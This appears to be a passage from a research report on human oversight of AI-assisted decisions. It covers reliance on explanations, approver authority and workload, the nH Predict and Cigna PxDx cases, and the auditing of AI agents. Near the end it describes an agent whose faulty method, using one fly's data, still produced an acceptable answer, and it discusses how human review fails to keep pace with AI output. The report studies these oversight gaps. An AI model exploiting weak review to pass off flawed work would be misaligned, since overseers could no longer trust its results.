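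*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea that people skip an explanation when reading it takes as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced these mistakes. People also made fewer of them when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

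This result shows that explanations can help, but the conditions were favourable. Whenever the AI was wrong, its highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error. A large language model's explanation of a wrong answer may have no such visible flaw.

An explanation sometimes exposes a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested one answer claiming that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share just under half. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong, while links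 to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. For correct answers without sources, an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%.

Sources help only people who look at them. In a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had given them a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. But *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, notes that few participants in earlier studies inspected the evidence behind the links.

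*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of support for people checking facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Each of 162 participants judged 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column below was calculated for this report from the paper's averages, so it is approximate.

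| Support | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, but the group that used the explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers, even though some explanations disagreed with the answer they were supposed to justify. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and confidence would probably choose the explanations, because they were fastest. The full article had an advantage over the explanations on answers that combined information from several places. A reader may need the whole text to find out what a summary omits.

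An explanation might do less harm if it also argued against the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. Those who saw only the answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 58.0%, and those who saw arguments for and against accepted 46.9%. Each group had only 25 people, so differences of this size could be chance.

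Palod and colleagues also tested reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models generate before answering. They conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this less strongly than they support their worry about one-sided arguments. People accepted 75.0% of the correct answers when shown traces, up from 60.4% with no explanation, but they accepted 54.0% of the wrong ones, almost the same as with no explanation. The finding about what people think they have learned is more secure. Participants rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards.

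The most encouraging recent result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 80 people on LSAT questions with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer found the right one in 27.5% of cases, compared with 47.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. With explanations, people also agreed more often with correct answers, and their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, higher than the AI's own. But Cohen and colleagues found that in visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

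The difference is likely because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, whereas a description in words is a poor guide to a visual pattern. That would fit Fok and Weld's theory, but each LSAT group had only 20 people, and Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from expert-written explanations on similar questions. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

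A deployer therefore can't assume that an explanation gives its approvers knowledge. It has to test the explanations on both right and wrong outputs, with the people who will use them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring how well a language model's justification helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The mistaken scores in Allegheny County

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to study people making real decisions because of a fault in Allegheny County's risk score. The county introduced the score in August 2016 and later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the inputs. Workers had therefore seen some scores that were too high or too low, though most were still close to the correct figure. In an analysis of 11,802 referrals, the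 researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

The software marked the calls with the highest placement scores as mandatory investigations, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of marked calls for investigation, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were even better at noticing risk that the score had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers accepted more than half of the calls scored too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers had good reasons for departing from the score.

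Workers had two sources of information that the fault did not affect: the call itself and the county's own records. They could open the records, which still showed a family's correct history even when the score treated parts of it as zero. A worker who compared the score with the records could therefore find the discrepancy.

The benefits approver may have no such independent source. Suppose her screen shows the claimant's earnings beside the recommendation, but both are based on the same faulty match. The earnings figure will agree with the recommendation, and she may reasonably feel reassured, even though the figure only repeats the error. The claimant's payslip, or a phone call to the claimant, would be an independent source.

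The Allegheny result has limits. Workers still sent most of the wrongly marked calls for investigation, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high. A score counts as mistaken here if it differs from what the model should have produced, whether or not it was wrong about the child. The study was also retrospective, so it could not separate the effect of the independent information from other influences. For instance, the workers had learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who started later would do as well.

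### The deployer owes the explanation, but the provider has the evidence

Some of what an approver needs to know is held outside her organisation. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so, as with the Houston school district's teacher ratings. The deployer may use a provider's software that runs on another company's model, and each company holds part of the record.

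Suppose the tribunal asks in autumn why the office stopped a payment in spring. The office probably has a log of the details it sent to the system and the recommendation it received. According to Piernot, such logs often omit the model version, the instructions it ran under, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds that turned its result into a recommendation. The provider may also have updated the model since, so running the file again might produce a different recommendation and would not explain the original one.

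Better logs would fix much of this, but the office would have to start keeping them before the decision, because details that no one recorded can't be recovered later. A log of the retrieved documents would have contained the stranger's earnings record, and a version number would let the provider identify the configuration in use that day. A log can also show that the approver opened a record, but not that she understood it, and even a perfect reconstruction of an output doesn't show whether the output was right.

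The office can learn from documentation what the system takes as input, how the provider tested it and where it tends to fail. But documentation doesn't show how often the system will fail on claimants unlike those in the tests, and it goes out of date when the provider changes the model. The approver also needs the information in a form she can use. An on-screen note that the system matched earnings to the claimant by name alone is more useful to her than a warning on page 60 of a manual.

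A contract can require the provider to announce updates, keep records for as long as claimants can appeal, and produce evidence for a hearing. It cannot by itself bind the provider's own suppliers, and it does not release the office from its duty to the claimant. The office has to negotiate these terms before it needs them. Most of these records help the office explain a decision afterwards, but the approver needs the information before she agrees.

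## What authority the approver needs

Suppose the benefits approver opens the earnings record, sees a stranger's date of birth and realises that the recommendation is wrong. Whether the claimant keeps her payment depends on what the office lets the approver do next. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, treats authority as permission to commit an organisation to something. The approver has that permission, because agreeing to the recommendation stops the payment. But it is fair to hold her accountable for agreeing only if she could have done something else.

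### Five powers

"Authority" covers at least five powers, and an approver may have some of them without the others.

| Power | What it lets the benefits approver do | How it can fail in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Change the outcome | Keep the payment running | The software issues the same stop again overnight |
| Ask for more evidence | Request a payslip from the claimant | Nobody handles the requests |
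| Delay | Hold the file until the payslip arrives | The payment stops at the end of the day anyway |
| Send the case elsewhere | Pass the file to a specialist in disputed earnings | The specialist returns it unread |
| Suspend the system | Halt recommendations that match earnings by name alone | Only the provider can switch the feature off |

An approver who is sure a decision is wrong needs only the power to change it. If she only suspects a mistake, she needs to be able to ask for evidence and delay the decision, because either agreeing or refusing could be wrong. Each of those powers is of little use without the other. If the payment continues during the delay, the office risks a few weeks' money, but if it stops, the delay harms the claimant much as a wrong approval would.

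The power to ask for evidence matters especially when the approver sees only a summary. In Hill's example, an analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Caveats can drop out along the way without anyone making an obvious error, so the executive has permission to decide without having the grounds to do so. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how often this happens, but an approver who can call for the original assessment has at least some protection against it.

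Suspending the system is different because it affects everyone's files. One wrong match suggests others, and the approver's four colleagues may be looking at them. But suspension halts 2,000 recommendations a day, so an office can reasonably reserve that decision for the manager. The approver then needs a quick way to reach the manager, who is accountable for what happens if she hears of the fault and leaves the system running.

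Sterz and colleagues set out what Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects the overseer of a high-risk system to be able to do, where appropriate. Two items on the list concern authority, namely the power to disregard, override or reverse an output and the power to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The list does not include asking for evidence, delaying a case or sending it elsewhere, which are often more useful powers in an office. Sterz and colleagues also mention letting the overseer slow the system's output rather than stop it.

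### Formal and usable authority

An approver's formal authority is whatever the office's rules permit, but her usable authority is limited to what she can do on an ordinary working day without excessive effort or fear of the consequences. The gap depends mainly on how much work an override takes, what targets she has to meet, and what happens to people who override.

The effort of overriding can be enough to undermine review, because each mistake an approver corrects leaves her less time to find the others. Suppose each override in the benefits office requires a form and a supporting note, which together take ten minutes. An approver who catches all 20 of her day's wrong recommendations spends 200 of her 360 minutes overriding them. That leaves about 25 seconds for each of the other 380 files, less than half the average she started with.

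A target can make it impossible for an approver to do her job correctly, even if the rules give her full authority over every file. If the manager expects approvers to agree with 98% of recommendations, each can override only eight a day. About 20 of the recommendations an approver sees each day are wrong, so to meet the target she must let at least 12 mistakes through.

Managers have reason to monitor overrides. People sometimes reject correct outputs, and a benefits office should not treat similar claimants differently because one approver distrusts software. But a target for agreement measures how often approvers follow the system, not whether their decisions are correct. The office could instead check a sample of approvals and overrides against the facts and judge approvers on the results. Approvers who override often but are usually right would then not be penalized.

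An override that makes no difference is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. An override that would earn the approver a reprimand is a real option, but an unattractive one. Their example of an unattractive option is pressing a stop button for fun and halting a production line, but the approver has good reason to override and would be punished for doing the right thing. If she approves anyway, she bears some responsibility because she could have refused. The manager who threatened the reprimand is responsible too, and if the approver would lose her job for overriding, it seems harsh to blame her much.

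### An experiment with fewer choices

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how restricting people's options affects their sense of responsibility. They had 274 people recruited online oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. Thirty seconds into each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, such as landing or flying higher, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

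One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. During the first nine flights, the available actions always included the right one. On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had at least one bad outcome. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

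People with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. On the first nine flights, they decided faster and more accurately. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in felt responsibility, accuracy or speed.

The accuracy of the one-action group is weak evidence of their judgment, since any action they could select was correct. More surprisingly, people with two actions did no better than people with six. The likely reason is that the AI removed mainly options that few participants would have picked. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that when the researchers left wrong actions selectable, they kept the ones that people in a previous study had chosen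 most often.

People in the one-action group could still reject the action offered, and did so in 22 of 700 decisions, compared with 11, 6 and 11 in the groups with two, four and six actions. (These figures add up to 50, but the paper elsewhere gives the total as 44.) Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was rare because it could not save the drone, which made it a pseudo-option. They conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But they warn that designers might add a choice only for appearances.

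The experiment gives some reason to take that warning seriously. Nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, yet people who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible than people who had one. They may have felt this way because they appeared to have a choice. Or they may have been thinking of drones they had crashed earlier, which the one-action group had far fewer chances to do. Either way, an approver's blaming herself for a bad decision doesn't show that she could have prevented it.

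Faas and colleagues measured only how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. The participants were not experts in drones or oversight, and no real drone was at risk. The questionnaire asked about the overseer, the system and its developer, but not about the organisation that deployed it. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the system, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

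In the earlier paper, people with one action felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten flights. An approver who spends months agreeing with a system she can't influence might stop looking closely, though a 40-minute experiment can't show that.

### The nH Predict case

A dispute over an American health insurer shows how a target might restrict people's formal authority. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, developed nH Predict, software used for patients with private Medicare Advantage plans who are recovering in nursing homes after leaving hospital. The software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical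 of the industry.

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had given its staff targets for staying close to these predictions. According to internal documents cited by STAT and described in a report reposted by the AI Incident Database, case managers had to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One former case manager, Lynch, told STAT that the company had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on her paperwork.

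*Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' entry for STAT's series, describes the 1% figure as an overall target, so individual patients could presumably stay longer than predicted. But suppose a case manager has 30 patients whose predicted stays average 16.6 days, or 498 days in total. If the company applied the target to her patients as a group, their actual total could differ from the prediction by only about five days. One patient who needed ten extra days would put her over the limit unless others left earlier than predicted.

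The prediction of 16.6 days comes from the case of a patient named Walter, whose records the STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained. Walter's insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that Walter had recovered enough to lose coverage. The prediction was therefore part of at least one coverage assessment, though this doesn't show that the doctor would have decided differently without it.

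UnitedHealth denies that its nH Predict software decides anything. It told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions follow the Medicare agency's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit over the software has no merit. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports the company's position that only medical directors make coverage decisions, and that the tool suggests care and helps families plan. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

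The company's reply and STAT's reporting could both be accurate. Medical directors may make every formal decision while the case managers who deal with patients and prepare recommendations work under a target. The doctors would then have formal authority, but their ability to use it would depend on what reaches them and how the company evaluates them. The reply does not settle this because it covers only who makes the decision, not the alleged pressure on the people who shape it.

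Patients and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of their claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that they overpaid, because their premiums were meant to buy review by people with real authority to decide and the company used nH Predict instead.

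In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that bears directly on whether approvers can use their authority. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents going back to November 2017 on how care coordinators and medical directors who recommend care after a hospital stay are evaluated, paid and disciplined. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether the designers of the nH Predict software meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but not the source code. The company objected that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that the software makes coverage determinations, and the court left that question for later.

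The order also mentions a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the plaintiffs' account but does not show whether targets, the software or some other change caused the increase.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict replaced clinicians' decisions. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose expert evidence for a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the rates it had filed with regulators. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the company has since filed a new answer to the complaint and that the court has not certified a class.

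### Explaining a decision that the system made

Some workers have to answer for decisions they don't formally make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in jobs where software allocated work or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. They distinguish three roles AI can have in a workplace.

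- As an *assistant*, it supports a worker who decides. A radiologist may use software that flags possible abnormalities, but she makes the diagnosis and answers for it.
- As an *arbiter*, it makes a decision that a worker has to explain. The finance workers told customers whether underwriting software had approved their loans.
- As a *manager*, it sets the expected course of action. Software assigned restaurant workers to stations, for example, and recommended candidates to a recruiting director.

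Lee and colleagues call a finance worker in this position an "explainer-of-record". One banker described customers who had been refused a loan: "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances who received opposite decisions, and he could not tell them why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after medical problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the software had not given these causes proper weight, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result.

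Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability-authority asymmetry". They recommend explanations that workers can pass on to customers, including what would have to change for a different result, and a way for workers to correct a decision when the software has missed something. The explanations would make the conversation easier, but only the power to correct the decision would give the worker authority over it. Without that power, a bank can fairly hold her accountable for explaining the refusal honestly, but not for the refusal itself.

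When AI has the manager role, workers may have authority that is hard to use. The recruiting director could reject a recommendation, but he said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." At a restaurant chain, staff followed the schedule for a while after someone visited to check, then drifted back to their own arrangements. A supply chain analyst saw this differently, because colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. Asking people to justify a departure seems reasonable in that setting, but it becomes a problem when they never have to justify agreeing, even with a weak recommendation.

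The benefits office's software could have any of these roles without a change to its code. It is an assistant if approvers can override it freely, a manager if they must agree with 98% of its recommendations, and an arbiter if their overrides have no effect. An organisation may call its software an assistant in its procedures but use it as a manager or arbiter.

The interviews show how these arrangements can feel to workers, but not how common they are. Each of the AI's roles was also mostly found in one line of work, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether differences between workers came from the role or the industry. They did not interview the people who chose or designed the systems, who might have described the workers' powers differently.

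People who lack authority sometimes take it unofficially. Faas and colleagues recount a case study of loan officers who mainly entered applicants' details into an AI system and passed on its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the details to influence the results. An officer who does this for a deserving applicant may reach a better decision than the software would have. But the bank's records then contain false information and attribute the officer's decision to the system, so anyone who later asks why the bank made the loan will examine the system instead of the officer.

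## How much time a review takes

An approver who has all the powers she needs still can't use them if she lacks the time to find out that a recommendation is wrong. The benefits office gives its approvers an average of 54 seconds a file. Whether that is enough depends on how long a proper review takes and how many files the office expects each approver to clear. Even a careful 12-minute review comes too late if the claimant's payment stopped last month and she has since lost her flat.

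### The workload calculation

Suppose a proper review in the benefits office takes 12 minutes. In that time the approver opens the earnings record, compares it with the claimant's details, reads any recent letters and notes what she found. The office can then work out how many approvers it needs:

approvers needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ minutes available per approver

Reviewing 2,000 cases a day at 12 minutes each takes 24,000 minutes. Each approver has six hours (360 minutes) a day, so the office needs 67 approvers (24,000 ÷ 360 = 66.7). It has five, who together can properly review 150 cases a day.

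Sixty-seven approvers is a minimum. If one is ill, the other 66 can review only 1,980 files, and the remaining 20 files have to wait or get less attention. If the approvers catch all 100 of the day's wrong recommendations and each override takes ten minutes, the office needs 70.

The figure of 12 minutes should come from a test. The office could give experienced staff a sample of files with known mistakes, set no target, and measure how long they take to find the mistakes. Timing its approvers at their usual work would not show how long a review needs, since they spend 54 seconds on a file because that is all the time they have.

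A narrow check might fit into 54 seconds. If the screen showed the claimant's date of birth beside the one on the earnings record, an approver could compare them in a moment. She could then fairly answer for that comparison, but not for the whole decision to stop the payment.

### Four ways to close the gap

If the office hired 62 more approvers, a person would properly review every file and could fairly answer for the result, provided she also had the necessary knowledge, authority and competence. But if a clerk working without the system would need 15 minutes a file, the office would save only a fifth of the labour, and it would have to pay for the software out of that saving.

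It could instead cut the number of cases to 150 a day, for example by checking each claimant's earnings less often. The five approvers could answer for those 150, but the manager would have to answer for the consequences of checking less often, such as overpayments that last longer.

Sorting by risk is often more practical. About 250 of the day's files belong to claimants who share a name with someone else in the earnings database, and those files contain about 80 of the 100 mistakes. Nine approvers could review all of them at 12 minutes each, or eleven if overrides still took ten minutes. But nobody would review the other 1,750 files, which contain about 20 mistakes. Whoever chose the sorting rule should answer for those mistakes. The office would also need to check a random sample of the low-risk files, because a rule based on known mistakes will miss new kinds.

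Finally, the office could admit that the system decides some cases by itself. This may bring legal duties that don't apply when a person decides, and it may worry claimants. But claimants would know that nobody has looked at their file, which gives them a reason to ask for a review, and the office couldn't blame an approver for a file she had no time to read. If the office sorts files by risk, it must also admit that the system decides the ones no one reviews.

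Having five approvers click through all 2,000 files is cheaper than hiring more people and less awkward than admitting that the decisions are automated. Every decision then has a named approver, but the approvers can't fairly be held accountable for most of the decisions under their names.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on a system that the US health insurer Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis, and flags any mismatch. Doctors employed by Cigna, called medical directors, then sign the denials in batches.

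According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

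At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. A doctor who reviews claims for six hours a day has 240 hours in two months (40 working days), so the denials would have taken less than half of one doctor's time. At five minutes a claim, Cigna would have needed 105 doctors.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require hiring many more medical directors. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims without looking at them because a review could cost more than the claim. Muney said the list let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

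A doctor's reading of the file matters because the list can be wrong, as it was for Nick van Terheyden. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying in a letter signed by a medical director that the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. One case can't show how often the system was wrong, but the reason for this test was in the patient's file, which the PxDx process did not require anyone to open.

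Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. The former doctors who described the process were anonymous, but an internal spreadsheet listed how many cases each medical director had handled. The documents do not show how many claims PxDx approved.

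Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they claim that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding. If that were all PxDx did, 1.2 seconds might be enough, since checking whether two codes match takes no medical training. But the letter to van Terheyden gave a medical reason and carried a doctor's signature. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna could not easily have called these denials automated.

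### Experiments on time pressure

Most people who review AI output have more than 1.2 seconds, but experiments suggest that milder time pressure can also make them rely more on the AI. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

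In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with timers on the screen. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, time pressure cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41 and raised the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. Their average score fell only from 77% to 74%, probably because the AI was usually right, so following it was a quick way to get a good answer. Among people without AI help, the average score fell further, from 66% to 51%.

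Asking people to answer before seeing the recommendation reduced this problem. Under time pressure, they followed 44% of the faulty recommendations, but they took 55 seconds a puzzle. An office that adopts this safeguard has to allow for the extra time.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant increase in reliance. Each participant switched between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes, and people who had worked with a timer tended to keep working quickly after it was removed. If approvers behave the same way, their reviews may not become careful again immediately after a manager relaxes a daily target.

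The participants in those experiments were not experts. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them qualified pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, while shown an AI's estimate. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

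The AI improved the experts' estimates on average, with or without the countdown. But in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the level needed for a particular DNA test. The countdown did not change how often this happened, with 19 cases with it and 19 without. It did seem to make the mistakes larger, as the average error in those cases was 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it.

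The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk from a wrong estimate is higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary day-to-day inconsistency. With only 19 cases in each group, the difference in the size of the mistakes could also be due to chance.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same 28 people's answers. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), the AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

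Other research is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. The effect may vary with which part of the task is hurried. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less, perhaps because keeping their first answer was quickest. In the benefits office, agreeing with the system is quickest, so time pressure probably makes people agree with it more often.

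A countdown also poorly reproduces time pressure at work. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than a time limit on each one. Still, the experiments show that even trained people with a direct view of the evidence can give an AI more weight when they hurry.

### When output grows faster than review

An office may start with enough reviewers and then have too few as AI increases the amount of work. Software companies provide good evidence of this because they keep detailed records of who reviewed what. Developers usually submit changes to a program as "pull requests", which a colleague can comment on before approving.

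*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. By the end of the period studied, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

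The company's pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Unless reviewers worked longer hours, the company had to halve the time spent on each one or leave some without human review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
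| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the table does not measure attention directly. But a typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

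Quality did not fall suddenly. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps some earlier human review was unnecessary. However, He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain. They recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Somebody could then answer for the decision to reduce review, which would otherwise happen gradually.

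Reviewers at this company did not seem to give AI-written code lighter treatment. For the same author in the same month, an AI-written change was about as likely as any other to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use and typically a smaller share of those with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

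The review rate was much lower, under 30%, for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Their rate was only about 50% even in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written changes, so AI can't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another analysis of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review.

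### Review before or after the effect

Software developers can often reverse a bad change. The benefits office can restore a payment but can't undo an eviction, so 12 minutes of review help the claimant more before the payment stops than afterwards. The timing also matters in law, because the UK's Information Commissioner's Office considers when a person became involved in a decision.

Reviewing decisions afterwards takes less time, because an organisation can review only the ones people complain about, and few people complain. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. PBS News Hour, citing federal data, reported that US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed roughly 98,000, or about 0.2%. People with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, but many will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars to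 avoid the trouble. An organisation that relies on appeals to find its mistakes will probably leave most of them uncorrected.

Cigna says PxDx doesn't deny anyone care, because the review comes after the treatment. The distinction is fair, since an insurer can repay money more easily than it can make up for a missed operation. But van Terheyden still had to appeal twice to get his $350 test covered. A better compromise for the benefits office is to give each claimant a month to object before the payment stops, although somebody must have time to read each reply.

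AI agents make reviews harder to time because they carry out many steps in a row. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that an agent can merge several decision points into one continuous run, so the chance to intervene may have passed by the time a person sees the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, compares three ways of overseeing agents, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks.

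Auditing an agent's work afterwards means reconstructing what it did. This can take longer than the task seems to justify. In one example, five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. They exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Checking only the answer would be faster but can miss serious faults. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used data from only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

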